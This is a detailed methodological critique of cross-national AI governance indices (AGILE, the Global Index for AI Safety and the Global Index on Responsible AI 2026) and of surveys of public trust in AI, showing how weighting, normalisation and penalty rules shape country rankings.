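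### From yes-or-no answers to a total

Many of the governance indicators are yes-or-no questions scored 0 or 100, such as whether the country has published a national AI strategy. All 40 countries have one, so this indicator doesn't affect their ranking.

The indicator for a comprehensive AI law gives 100 points for a law in force, 50 for a public draft or a law that has yet to take effect, and 0 for anything less. EU members get 100 for the AI Act, which the *Global Index for AI Safety* left out. South Korea gets 50 because its law, passed in December 2024, was not due to take effect until January 2026. That is a little harsh on South Korea, since most of the AI Act's obligations did not apply yet either.

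For quantities such as patents or investment, the AGILE Index scores the national total and the figure per head (or relative to GDP) separately, then averages the two scores. A country with 5 points for its total and 3 for its per-head figure gets 4. This is a reasonable compromise between rewarding large countries and small, rich ones, but a reader who sees only the average cannot tell which kind of country received it.

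The AGILE Index then averages the indicators in each dimension, the dimensions in each pillar, and the four pillars to get the total score. It also rescales most dimensions built on quantities to an average of 50, but not those based on surveys or governance instruments. The risk exposure score is reversed by subtracting it from 100.

Although every average uses equal weights, the indicators end up with very different shares of the total.

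| Indicator in the 2025 edition | Calculation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | 1/4 × 1/2 | 12.5% |
| National AI governance body | 1/4 × 1/7 | 3.6% |
| AI publications | 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/4 | 2.1% |
| AI safety publications | 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/3 | 1.7% |
| Comprehensive AI law | 1/4 × 1/7 × 1/3 | 1.2% |

The incident count therefore has about ten times the nominal weight of a comprehensive AI law. This ratio is probably unintended. It arises because the governance environment pillar has only two dimensions and one of them has a single indicator. Incident counts are also unreliable, which makes them an odd choice for the most heavily weighted indicator in the index.

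### The same count with a different score

The basic formula for quantities is a rescaled z-score:

score = 25 × (value − mean) / spread + 50

The AGILE Index gives a country at the average 50 points and adds or subtracts 25 for each standard deviation above or below it. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 100 become 100. Both editions call the measure of spread the "variance", but a worked table in the 2024 edition uses the standard deviation. The standard deviation must be what was intended, because using the variance would give all 14 countries in the table scores between 49 and 52.

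The table counts each country's important AI systems. The United States has 255, China has 44, and Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates have none. The mean is 32.1 and the standard deviation is 67.0, which gives China 54 points.

Now suppose that the index grows to 40 countries and that none of the 26 newcomers has built an important system. China still has 44, but the mean falls to 11.25 and the standard deviation to 41.7:

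with 14 countries: 25 × (44 − 32.1) / 67.0 + 50 = 54

with 40 countries: 25 × (44 − 11.25) / 41.7 + 50 = 70

| Country | AI systems | Score among 14 | Score among 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 255 | 100 | 100 |
| United Kingdom | 54 | 58 | 76 |
| China | 44 | 54 | 70 |
| Germany | 17 | 44 | 53 |
| Japan | 2 | 39 | 44 |
| Brazil | 0 | 38 | 43 |

China gains 15 points without building any new AI systems, and Germany moves from below average to above average. The United States gains nothing because it already had the maximum score. In practice, some of the added countries had built AI systems, so the real shift would be smaller.

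A larger group can reverse the order of two countries. In this example, the American lead over China shrinks from 46 points to 30 when the group grows from 14 countries to 40. If a second indicator had the same weight, a fixed scale and a Chinese lead of 40 points, the United States would average about 3 points ahead in the smaller group and 5 points behind in the larger one, although neither country had changed.

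Zeng and colleagues noticed that the American figure is so large that it sets the scale for every country. Under the basic formula, Japan, with two systems, and Brazil, with none, score only a point apart. For data like these, the index therefore adds percentile-fit normalisation, which scores all the countries, removes one band of them, and repeats the calculation on the rest until it has dealt with four bands. In their table this raises China from 54 to 65 and lowers Japan from 39 to 15, leaving more room to separate the countries at the bottom.

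The published description is not enough to reproduce those figures. For example, removing the United States and applying the formula to the other 13 countries would give China a score of 86. Percentile-fit scores also depend on the comparison group, because the countries in the index determine both the bands and the averages within them.

Scores of this kind cannot show whether the world as a whole is getting safer. If every country's figure doubles, the mean and the standard deviation double too, and all the scores stay the same. Zeng and colleagues report that documented AI incidents rose by 104 per cent in 2024. A rise of that size in every country would have left every risk score unchanged. American incidents rose by 80 per cent, less than the overall rise, so the United States' risk score may have improved even though the country had many more incidents than the year before.

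The yes-or-no indicators do not have this problem. South Africa had no AI strategy in the first edition and had one by the second. Under the 2025 rules, a strategy adds up to 3.6 points to a country's total, and South Africa's gain did not lower any other country's score. But the total combines both kinds of score, so a reader who sees a country rise by three points cannot tell whether its government acted or the group of countries changed.

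### The ten-point gap between income groups

In the 2025 edition, high-income countries average 55 points, and upper- and lower-middle-income countries average 45. The published pillar averages show which pillars account for the gap.

| Pillar | High-income | Other countries | Difference | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development | 48 | 24 | 24 | 6.0 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 | −1 | −0.25 |
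| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 | −3 | −0.75 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 10 | 10.0 |

The development and instruments pillars add 11 points to the gap, and the other two reduce it by one. Two pillars therefore account for the whole gap, although each of the four has a nominal weight of 25 per cent.

This is partly because countries differ much more on those two pillars. Development scores run from 9.2 to 94.2 and instruments scores from 10.7 to 99.9, while scores on the other two pillars are closer together. The governance environment pillar combines two dimensions that tend to cancel out, because rich countries have better-run governments but also more recorded AI incidents. Something similar happens in the effectiveness pillar, where the public in poorer countries is generally more positive about AI but vulnerable groups in richer countries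 are more likely to be online.

Much of the gap therefore reflects development rather than governance. Without the development pillar, the averages would be 57.3 for rich countries and 52 for poorer ones, a gap of about 5 points. Poorer countries might even score higher if the index measured governance relative to development, since their instruments score exceeds their development score by 14 points, compared with 10 for rich countries. That comparison is rough because the two pillars use different kinds of scale.

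Paruolo and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in the 2008 Index of African Governance, which ranked 48 countries on five pillars that its developers meant to count equally. Four of the pillars each accounted for roughly 50 to 63 per cent of the variation in the overall index, but the pillar on the rule of law accounted for 76 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the pillars are correlated. That index was still fairly well balanced compared with the AGILE Index, in which two of the four pillars contribute nothing to the gap between rich and poorer countries.

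The scores don't establish that the gap has narrowed since 2024, when nine high-income countries led the BRICS by about 13 points, because the second edition compares different countries using different indicators. Such changes can affect the results considerably. On the governance environment pillar, high-income countries led by 9.2 points in the first edition and trailed by one point in the second, and it seems unlikely that the quality of government in rich countries fell so sharply within 18 months.

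The 2025 averages also do not fit the published method, so some part of the calculation must differ from its description. Rescaling the three development dimensions to an average of 50 should give the 40 countries an average of about 50 on that pillar. But both income groups average less than 50, so all the countries together must too. Cutting off scores at 100 can lower an average by at most about 3 points, too little to explain the difference.

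Like the AGILE Index, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that richer countries lead. Of the 24 countries it covers, the 13 high-income ones are well ahead of the rest in overall readiness. The eight upper-middle-income countries do about as well as the three poorer ones, so readiness doesn't rise steadily with income.

### How China took first place from the United States

The United States led the first edition with 72.3 points, and China was second with 68.5. In the second edition, China was first and the United States second. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall primarily to a "more lenient policy trend on AI legislation" and add that China's policies were more consistent. Their example of the American trend is the repeal of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and the 2024 edition had listed as American AI legislation.

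The repeal came in time to affect the scores, because the index uses information on laws up to March 2025. According to the OECD (2026), a new executive order revoked the old one in January 2025 and told federal agencies to favour innovation and competition.

The effect of the repeal on the total is small, however. A comprehensive AI law is one of three indicators in the legislation dimension, which is one of seven dimensions in one of four pillars. The group does not rescale this dimension, so the arithmetic is simple:

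from 100 to 50 on the indicator: 50 / (3 × 7 × 4) = 0.6 points

from 100 to 0 on the indicator: 100 / (3 × 7 × 4) = 1.2 points

from 100 to 0 on the whole dimension: 100 / (7 × 4) = 3.6 points

The relevant figure is probably 0.6, because the group counts the United States as drafting a new law, which earns 50 points. China needed to gain more than 3.8 points on the United States to overtake it. Even if the United States had lost all its points for legislation and nothing else had changed, it would still have been narrowly ahead.

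The explanation has two further problems. First, China is still drafting a comprehensive AI law, so under the 2025 rules it should also get 50 points. The repeal would then only have brought the United States down to China's level. Second, the scoring rules in the pre-release version of July 2025 give the United States as an example of a country that gets the full 100 points for having a comprehensive law in force. If the group scored it that way, the repeal did not lower its score on this indicator. Zeng and colleagues revised the paper later that month, and the example may be left over from before the repeal.

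So most of the swing must come from elsewhere. The larger group of countries could have contributed. If China gained 15 points on every national total in the development pillar, as in the AI systems example, while the United States stayed at the ceiling, China would gain about 1.9 points overall, since national totals make up half of that pillar. The effect on the per-head half could be in either direction, because the added countries include both poorer countries and small, rich ones with a lot of AI.

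The larger group would have lowered China's score on incidents. In the first edition, the United States accounted for 67 per cent of the incidents involving the 14 countries and China for 9.3 per cent. If 26 countries with no incidents were added, the American score would stay at its worst possible value and China would lose about 0.8 points. On these rough figures, the change of group might explain about a point of the swing.

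Changes to the indicators could matter about as much. The 2025 edition added nine indicators and dropped several, including public spending on AI, the number of listed AI companies, and the number of projects that use AI for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The United States had 43 per cent of those projects, and China's share of them was noticeably smaller than its share of research papers on the same goals. The project count made up 2.1 per cent of the 2024 total, so dropping it could have lowered the United States' score relative to China's by up to about two points. Three of the new indicators concern the public's awareness and opinion of AI, where China does better than the United States. They would help China only if its lead on them is larger than its lead on the older survey questions.

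The cooperation score also uses a new list of nine international agreements, including the Paris summit statement, which China signed and the United States did not. If the agreements count equally, the United States lost about 0.2 points by not signing.

New data and definitions also make the editions harder to compare. The second edition uses more than 20 additional sources and a different method for identifying papers on AI governance. The first edition searched titles and abstracts for words such as "governance", "policy" or "ethics", then used language models to remove irrelevant papers. The second searched titles for a separate list of terms, including "privacy" and "transparency". The first edition reported that 3 to 4 per cent of AI papers dealt with governance, while the second gives 10.4 per cent for 2020 and about 14 per cent for 2024. Most of that increase is surely due to the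 change in definition. The editions also treat missing data differently, and the second partly relies on growth rates from earlier years.

Some of the swing is probably real. China's Institute of Scientific and Technical Information publishes a separate AI innovation index covering 46 countries. 刘 (2026) reported in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* that the American lead over China on that index fell from 22.02 points in 2023 to 19.96 in 2024 and 17.95 in 2025. But the United States has come first in all seven years of that index, by a wide margin. The two indices measure different things, so China could be behind on innovation and ahead on governance. The *Global Index for AI Safety*, which Zeng's own group released five months before the second AGILE edition, placed China third, behind the United States and the United Kingdom.

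Chinese public money funds the AGILE Index, and some readers will suspect that this explains the result. Nothing in the published method openly favours China, and the innovation index, produced by a Chinese institute, puts the United States first year after year. The stronger objection is that the index team changed so much at once that readers cannot check its explanation of the result. The team could settle the question by rescoring the original 14 countries' 2024 data with the 2025 indicators, definitions and comparison group. Any remaining difference between the two years would then reflect what the countries had done.

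## Measuring public trust in AI across countries

Index builders can look up laws, research papers and signed declarations, but they need surveys to measure public trust, and the answers depend heavily on the question. "Trust in AI" can mean trust in AI systems, in the companies that make them or in the regulators who oversee them, and willingness to use AI is sometimes used as a proxy for all three.

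The most detailed source is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study that the accounting firm KPMG helped fund. It surveyed 48,340 adults online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, a little over a thousand in each. Overall, 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, 35 per cent were unwilling and 19 per cent were neither. The share willing to trust ranged from 25 per cent in Finland to 79 per cent in Nigeria.

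### What the surveys ask

Gillespie and colleagues define trust in an AI system as a willingness to be vulnerable to it, for example by relying on its output or giving it personal data. They randomly assigned each respondent questions about one of three applications or about AI in general. In healthcare, 52 per cent were willing to trust AI, compared with 42 per cent in hiring and promotion. An index builder who used only the healthcare answers would therefore report trust ten percentage points higher than one who used only the hiring answers.

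The team also asked whether AI systems seem trustworthy, and 58 per cent said yes. That is more than the 46 per cent who would trust them, probably because calling a system trustworthy involves no risk. More people thought well of AI's technical ability (65 per cent) than of its safety and ethics (52 per cent), and the second figure is more relevant to an index of AI safety.

Trust in companies is a separate matter. Gillespie and colleagues asked how confident people were that big technology companies would develop and use AI in the public's best interests. Morning Consult, which published *The AI Trust Report* (2026), instead asks people in more than 40 countries whether they trust particular brands to "do the right thing". A national average of these answers depends on which brands the pollster includes and how well people know them.

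Trust in governments to use AI is different from trust in them to regulate it, since a government can be a strict regulator and a careless user. The Melbourne team asked about confidence in governments to develop and use AI, and the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) also deals with how people see governments' use of AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. The closest question in the Melbourne survey is whether current laws and safeguards are adequate, and 43 per cent of respondents think they are.

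Use is the easiest of the four to measure. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 21 countries for Google and found that in all but one, more than half of respondents had used an AI application in the past year. But people can use AI without trusting it. In the Melbourne survey, 66 per cent use AI at least every few months and only 46 per cent are willing to trust it, so at least a fifth of people seem to do this.

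### Why the questions rank countries differently

These are results for eight of the 47 countries, in per cent.

| Country | Willing to trust AI systems | Think current rules are adequate | Use AI at least every few months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79 | 70 | 92 |
| Norway | 54 | 51 | 71 |
| Hungary | 54 | 45 | 50 |
| Israel | 51 | 36 | 68 |
| Latvia | 47 | 52 | 72 |
| United States | 41 | 29 | 53 |
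| Lithuania | 34 | 50 | 69 |
| Finland | 25 | 23 | 55 |

An index could rank either Hungary or Lithuania higher, depending on which question its builder chooses. Hungary is 20 points ahead of Lithuania on trust in AI systems, but 5 points behind on the adequacy of rules and 19 points behind on use.

The answers differ because each question also reflects something other than attitudes to AI. Use depends on whether people need AI for work or study. Confidence in regulation probably depends on what people think of their government in general, and many respondents judge foreign companies differently from domestic ones. Even among individuals, the measures are only partly related. The correlation between trust in AI systems and use is 0.48, so differences in one account for about 23 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation between trust and the perceived adequacy of rules is 0.67,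 which corresponds to about 45 per cent of the variation.

The same survey answers can also rank countries differently depending on how they are summarized. Hungary has a larger share of people willing to trust AI than Latvia, but Latvia has the higher average on the seven-point scale, 4.3 to Hungary's 4.1. The percentage doesn't measure how strongly people feel, while the average can hide a divided public. Index builders rarely have a strong reason to prefer either, so they should at least check whether the choice affects their ranking.

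### Trust is lower in richer countries

In the AGILE Index, public awareness of AI, trust in AI and optimism about AI tend to fall as GDP per head rises. Zeng and colleagues base this mainly on a 2024 Ipsos survey of 23,685 adults under 75 in 32 countries. Trust is high in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Mexico, and low in Sweden, the United States, France, Belgium and Canada.

The AGILE trust indicator combines responses to the statements that companies using AI will protect the respondent's personal data and that AI will not discriminate against any group. It therefore mixes trust in companies with trust in systems. A related indicator of people's expectations gives credit for neutral answers as well as positive ones. It also includes agreement that AI will "profoundly change my daily life", which someone who dreads AI could endorse.

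At least eight of the index's 40 countries have no figures from the Ipsos survey. Zeng and colleagues estimate missing indicators from others in the same dimension, including the share of businesses that have adopted or are exploring AI. For some countries, the estimate of public trust may therefore partly reflect businesses' interest in AI.

None of this has much effect on the AGILE total, because trust is one of four indicators in one of five dimensions in one of four pillars, which gives it a nominal weight of 1.25 per cent. If trust were one of four equally weighted dimensions, its weight would be 25 per cent, and its link with income would affect the total much more.

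The Melbourne study finds the same pattern, but the size of the difference depends on the question. The table compares advanced and emerging economies, as the International Monetary Fund classifies them.

| Share of people who | Advanced (%) | Emerging (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least every few months | 58 | 80 | 22 |
| Have confidence in big technology companies | 64 | 84 | 20 |
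| Are willing to trust AI systems | 39 | 57 | 18 |
| Think current rules are adequate | 37 | 55 | 18 |
| Have confidence in their government's use of AI | 58 | 65 | 7 |

With a weight of 25 per cent, trust in AI systems would add 4.5 points to the average emerging economy's score relative to the average advanced one, while confidence in government would add less than 2. Income doesn't fully explain the differences in trust in AI. People in Norway, one of the richest countries in the survey, trust AI more than people in Mexico do, and Gillespie and colleagues suggest that training, experience of AI at work and trust in government may explain Norway's higher trust.

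### Sampling, translation and response style

Part of the difference between countries may come from how researchers collect the answers. Even a perfectly random sample of a thousand people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and two countries have to differ by about 4 points before the difference is statistically clear. In sixteen countries in the Melbourne study, from Latvia to Austria, between 40 and 47 per cent of people are willing to trust AI, so ranking these countries by their figures is mostly pointless.

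The samples are also unrepresentative in some countries. University graduates make up 87 per cent of the Indian sample and 31 per cent of the German one, and respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria are more urban than the population. Graduates generally trust AI more, so the samples probably overstate trust in emerging economies. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. But an online survey excludes people who are offline, and no adjustment can recover their opinions. The Ipsos survey behind the AGILE scores has the same limitation.

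Translation is harder to assess. Professional translators put the Melbourne questionnaire into each language, and separate translators put it back into English. This catches outright mistakes, but some languages lack distinctions that English makes. For example, the statement that AI applications are "safe and secure to use" is hard to translate into Spanish because "seguro" means both "safe" and "secure". The name of Argentina's security unit has the same ambiguity.

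People in different countries also use rating scales differently, with some readily agreeing with statements or choosing high numbers and others staying near the middle. Colombians rate the benefits of AI at 3.9 out of 5 and its risks at 3.8, both among the higher scores in the study, while the Japanese rate each at 3.1. An index of perceived benefits alone would put Colombia far ahead of Japan, but the two countries were almost level, at 4.1 and 4.0 out of 7, when respondents were asked directly whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

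Majorities in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates agree that AI regulation is needed, that it is adequate and that there is too much of it. These views aren't strictly contradictory, but people who tend to agree with any survey statement would give the same answers.

Response style can't explain the whole difference in trust, though. If people in emerging economies gave higher answers to every question, they would also report more worry about AI, but 56 per cent feel worried, compared with 64 per cent in advanced economies. In China, more than 80 per cent feel optimistic and only 43 per cent feel worried. So the difference in trust is probably real but smaller than it looks. Awareness shows a similar pattern. Emerging economies lead by 18 points when people rate their own knowledge of AI, but by only 9 when they have to say whether particular technologies use it.

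Survey designers could reduce the problem by asking everyone to rate the same fictional AI system. If one country's respondents rated it much higher than another's, the researchers could adjust the other answers accordingly. A cheaper option is to ask people to compare benefits with risks.

### Whether more trust should earn a higher score

The argument for counting trust as an achievement is that people trust AI when institutions govern it well, and that a distrustful public will forgo useful systems. Gillespie and colleagues provide some support for this. In their statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust combines belief in current safeguards with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in that predictor is associated with a 0.62 increase in trust, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and 0.11 for knowledge of AI. People who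 trust AI are also more likely to accept and use it.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person or thing trusted. On her view, more trust is not a sensible aim in itself, because people should trust what is trustworthy and refuse to trust what isn't. Survey questions on whether AI seems trustworthy don't show whether it is, because they too record opinions.

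O'Neill's view fits the evidence better. The predictor in the Melbourne model is the belief that safeguards work, which people may hold without knowing much about them. In the same survey, 83 per cent of respondents were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. People covered by the EU's AI Act were no more likely to consider regulation adequate than people in other advanced economies, although the survey took place before the act's first obligations applied. Finland has the lowest trust in AI of all 47 countries, yet Zeng and colleagues list it among the countries with the strongest general foundations for AI governance.

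Much of the world uses the same few AI products. The share of people willing to trust AI is three times as high in Nigeria as in Finland, but ChatGPT isn't three times as safe in Nigeria. The difference could be partly justified if the two countries use AI very differently. Otherwise, many Nigerians trust AI too much, many Finns trust it too little, or both.

The argument from adoption is also weaker than it sounds. In the 17 countries for which the Melbourne team has comparable figures, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while the share of employees using it at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent. The decline in trust did not prevent rapid adoption, though trust may still affect how people use AI, for example whether they check its output.

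Counting trust as an achievement can also reward deception. Suppose that a government conceals AI accidents, and that the country's trust score rises from 50 to 70 as a result. With four equally weighted dimensions, the total rises by five points:

0.25 × (70 − 50) = 5

A rise in trust alone does not make AI safer, and it may lead people who would have been careful to take more risks. Min-max scaling could make the resulting increase in a country's score larger. If the index rescales the survey's range of 25 to 79 per cent to 0 to 100 points, a rise of 20 percentage points in trust adds 37 points to the dimension and 9.3 to the total.

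A country that conceals AI accidents gains through higher public trust, and it gains again if the index also counts reported accidents. In the AGILE Index, the gain comes mainly through the incident score, because a 20-point improvement in that score adds 2.5 points to the total, while 20 points of trust add only 0.25.

### Alternatives to rewarding trust

The simplest alternative is to leave trust out of the total, and this choice can change which country ranks first. Without trust, the United States leads China in the *Global Index for AI Safety* by 76.0 to 72.7. If the index added trust in AI systems as a seventh pillar, with a seventh of the weight and the Melbourne percentages as scores, China would lead by 72.0 to 71.0. The drawback of leaving trust out is that the index then doesn't measure whether people refuse safe systems or rely on dangerous ones.

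A more ambitious option is to score how well trust matches independent evidence of safety:

trust dimension = 100 − |trust − safety|

This formula penalises too little trust as heavily as too much. An index meant to measure only danger could penalise only excess trust. For the two invented countries from the first section, the technical safety scores can serve as the evidence. Country A scores 80 for safety and 30 for trust, and Country B scores 55 for safety and 75 for trust.

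| Treatment of trust, with equal weights | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trust earns a higher score | 60.0 | 62.5 | B |
| Trust left out | 70.0 | 58.3 | A |
| Any mismatch lowers the score | 65.0 | 63.8 | A |
| Only excess trust lowers the score | 77.5 | 63.8 | A |

The mismatch formula would also remove the reward for concealment. If a country scores 50 on both safety and trust, and deception then raises trust to 70, its trust dimension falls from 100 to 80 and its total falls by five points.

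However, this works only if the government cannot manipulate the evidence of safety. If the safety score relies on reported accidents, concealing accidents could raise it from 50 to 70 as well. The mismatch would stay at zero, and the country would gain five points through technical safety. Current indices use research papers and patents, which are harder to hide but provide little evidence of whether systems are safe.

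The formula also compares scores that measure different things, so a country that scores 60 for both trust and safety doesn't necessarily have the right level of trust. A country that scores 20 for both would get full marks on the dimension, which is hard to defend in an index of safety. Errors in either the survey or the safety evidence would also affect the result.

For now, it is probably best to publish trust beside the total, with separate figures for trust in systems, companies and regulators, and a margin of error for each. Readers could then see that Finland has low trust but strong general governance, and decide whether Finns are too cautious. Scoring the mismatch would become more useful if outside evaluators regularly tested the systems that people in each country use.

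## The Global Index on Responsible AI 2026: declared weights and a penalty

The Global Index on Responsible AI scores 135 countries and territories on how they govern AI, with an emphasis on human rights. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa published the second edition in 2026. Its weights, data and scoring script are public, so outsiders can recalculate the scores, which they cannot do with the *Global Index for AI Safety*. The index also lowers a country's total if there is evidence that its government has used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks.

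For *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), more than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators, supported by seven regional organisations, collected evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. They assessed 376 laws, strategies and other policy frameworks, 828 government initiatives and 615 civil society initiatives. Researchers in each country read the documents in their original languages, which should make mistakes like the one about Argentina's police unit less likely. But the index includes only countries where the team found a suitable researcher. Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Russia are missing, so Norway ranked first without being compared with its closest neighbours.

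The index has 38 indicators. One is the penalty, and the other 37 belong to five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. Three pillars run across all five dimensions: AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions. Enabling conditions are general features of a country, such as the rule of law.

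The index mainly covers governance, one of the four broad dimensions of AI safety. It covers technical safety only through policies on the subject and has no indicator for public trust or international cooperation.

### What "Trust and Safety" measures

The Trust and Safety dimension measures whether a country has policies, active civil society groups and general conditions that might help make AI trusted and safe, not whether people actually trust AI or whether AI systems are safe.

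| Pillar | Indicators in Trust and Safety | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Safety and security; redress for people harmed; impact assessments; AI-facilitated misinformation and violence | 3% each |
| Civil society engagement | Work by civil society organisations on these subjects | 2% |
| Enabling conditions | Cybersecurity; data protection; data sharing; consumer protection; peace | 1.2% each |

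These shares follow from the published weights, and some comparisons with other dimensions are odd. For example, the proportion of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources makes up 3 per cent of the total, the same as its policies on AI safety and security.

In *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) give each AI policy indicator a maximum of 22 points. The type of document is worth up to 12 points, and the document's scope, public consultation, provisions for carrying it out and coverage of the topic are worth one point each. Government initiatives add two points each, up to six.

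A binding document gets only one point more than a non-binding one of the same type. This is surprising because Adams and colleagues treat the shortage of binding rules as one of their main findings. A training workshop can add twice as much as making a strategy binding. An institute that tests advanced models also counts as one initiative, the same as the workshop.

### Main results

The average score is about 35 out of 100. Norway leads with 75.3, followed by Italy (72.7) and Ireland (71.4), and South Sudan is last with 4.0. The United States is 27th and China 42nd, although they hold the top two places in both editions of the AGILE Index. The Global Index doesn't count research papers, patents or investment, so a country's size does not help its score.

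Trust and Safety has the highest average of the five dimensions, at 40. The Netherlands leads it with 83.7, ahead of Italy (79.5) and Bulgaria (77.7). China scores 64.2 and the United States 59.2. EU members do well partly because EU laws, including the AI Act, count toward their scores. Belgium, which came 39th out of 40 in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, is 16th out of 135.

Fifty-one per cent of the countries have a policy framework on AI safety and security, and 36 per cent have one on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence. Many of these frameworks may have little effect. Across all policy indicators, Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases where a framework existed. Training courses and workshops were the most common activity, found in 70 countries, while only 28 countries had set up independent oversight bodies.

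Adeleke and colleagues state that the index does not assess whether the measures work, so even evidence of implementation does not show that harm has fallen. The index therefore measures readiness, with an adjustment for one kind of result.

### Where 60, 10 and 30 come from

Within each dimension, the score is a weighted average of the three pillars:

dimension score = 0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions

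The average of the five dimensions is the raw total. Suppose that a country scores 70 on AI policy, 20 on civil society and 50 on enabling conditions in every dimension. Its raw total is:

0.6 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 42 + 2 + 15 = 59

The team gives reasons for these weights in an annex to the methodology. For the first edition, in 2024, members of the core team each divided 100 points among the pillars, based on how relevant each pillar was to responsible AI and to policy, and how good the data were. Government frameworks and actions received 80 per cent of the weight, and non-state actors 20 per cent.

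Adeleke and colleagues say the new weights keep the same logic. They regard government action as the main driver of responsible AI. They give civil society less weight because its influence on policy is indirect and its data are less comparable. Enabling conditions get 30 per cent because they affect what governments can achieve.

These reasons support the order of the weights but not the exact figures. The 30 per cent for enabling conditions cannot come from the 2024 exercise, which did not cover them because the first edition used them only to adjust the other scores. Dividing the remaining 70 per cent in the old ratio of 80 to 20 would give 56 per cent to policy and 14 per cent to civil society. The team instead chose 60 and 10, and reports no new exercise.

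The low weight for civil society also mixes how much civil society matters with how well the team can measure it. Adeleke and colleagues hope to raise the weight when the data improve. If they raise it, better data collection elsewhere in the index will change some countries' scores, even if nothing has changed in those countries.

Enabling conditions have a large effect at the bottom of the ranking. Kosovo scores zero on AI policy but has a total of 18.6, nearly all of it from enabling conditions. Seven of its 15 indicators in that pillar lacked data, and the team generally fills such gaps with averages from similar countries. Much of Kosovo's score is therefore probably based on other countries' data, and none of it reflects government action on AI.

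### How the penalty works

The 38th indicator records whether a national government has used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Researchers looked for cases of mass biometric surveillance, misuse in policing and criminal justice, social scoring, cyberattacks or disinformation, use in armed conflict, and discriminatory public services. They could also report other kinds of case. The number of cases determines a multiplier for the raw total.

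| Documented cases | Multiplier | Final score of the example country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 59.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 56.6 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 54.9 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 53.7 |
| 4 or more | 0.90 | 53.1 |

Researchers found at least one case in 35 countries, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance. Dividing each country's final score by the average of its five dimension scores gives the penalty it received. The Netherlands and China received the maximum penalty of 10 per cent, and Israel and Belarus received 9 per cent. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Brazil, Greece, India and Ukraine received 7 per cent, and the other 23 countries received 4 per cent.

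| Country | Raw total | Final score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 75.3 | 75.3 | 1 |
| France | 75.6 | 70.3 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 77.2 | 69.5 | 5 |
| United States | 57.4 | 53.3 | 27 |
| China | 48.4 | 43.6 | 42 |
| Belarus | 17.2 | 15.6 | 111 |

The penalty affects the ranking. Without it, the Netherlands would be first, France second and Norway third. China would be 36th instead of 42nd, and the United States 26th instead of 27th.

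### Why strengths can still offset misuse

The methodology's main text says the penalty ensures that governance failures "are not offset by stronger performance elsewhere", while the annex says only that documented misuse is "not fully offset". Neither description is quite right, because a country can fully offset the penalty by improving its other scores.

Suppose that the example country has four documented cases, which reduce its total from 59 to 53.1. If it raises its AI policy score from 70 to 81 and stops none of the misuse, it is back where it started:

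0.9 × (0.6 × 81 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 50) = 59.0

A government with one case of misuse could offset the penalty with seven more initiatives, provided that it spread them over at least three indicators in dimensions with three policy indicators each. The initiatives could all be training workshops.

The number of points deducted also depends on the raw total. The Netherlands loses 7.7 points for its four cases, Belarus loses 1.5 for three, and Myanmar loses 0.5 for one. Governments that do little to govern AI responsibly therefore lose the fewest points for misusing it. A fixed deduction of, say, three points per case would avoid this.

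The number of cases is also a crude measure of harm. Researchers could record only one case per category, so a facial recognition trial in one city could count the same as surveillance of a whole population. The first case lowers the total by 4 per cent and the fourth by only 1 per cent, so the penalty gives a government with three cases little reason to avoid a fourth. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may not capture the scale or severity of misuse, and that a country with serious violations may still score relatively well.

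### Openness and the number of documented cases

Researchers can document misuse only where somebody has exposed it. Nine of the top 20 countries have a penalty, compared with one of the bottom 20. Even after the penalty, the 35 penalised countries average about 45 points, while the other 100 average about 32.

As with counts of AI incidents, countries that use more AI and investigate it more freely probably record more cases. Adams and colleagues name the Netherlands as one of three notable examples of disclosure, because it has an open government law and a public register of government algorithms. The Netherlands also receives the maximum penalty. Turkmenistan, Azerbaijan and Egypt have no documented cases, which could mean that their governments don't misuse AI or that nobody there can safely investigate whether they do.

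Argentina has no penalty either, despite the surveillance functions of its police unit. This may be correct, since researchers need evidence that a government has used a system. But a ministry that has used one can also avoid the penalty by giving vague answers.

Adams and colleagues recognise that "detection bias" may disadvantage more transparent countries. They reply that researchers found cases in a wide range of countries, so collecting such evidence is feasible. That is true, but finding some cases in China and Saudi Arabia does not show that researchers find the same share there as in the Netherlands.

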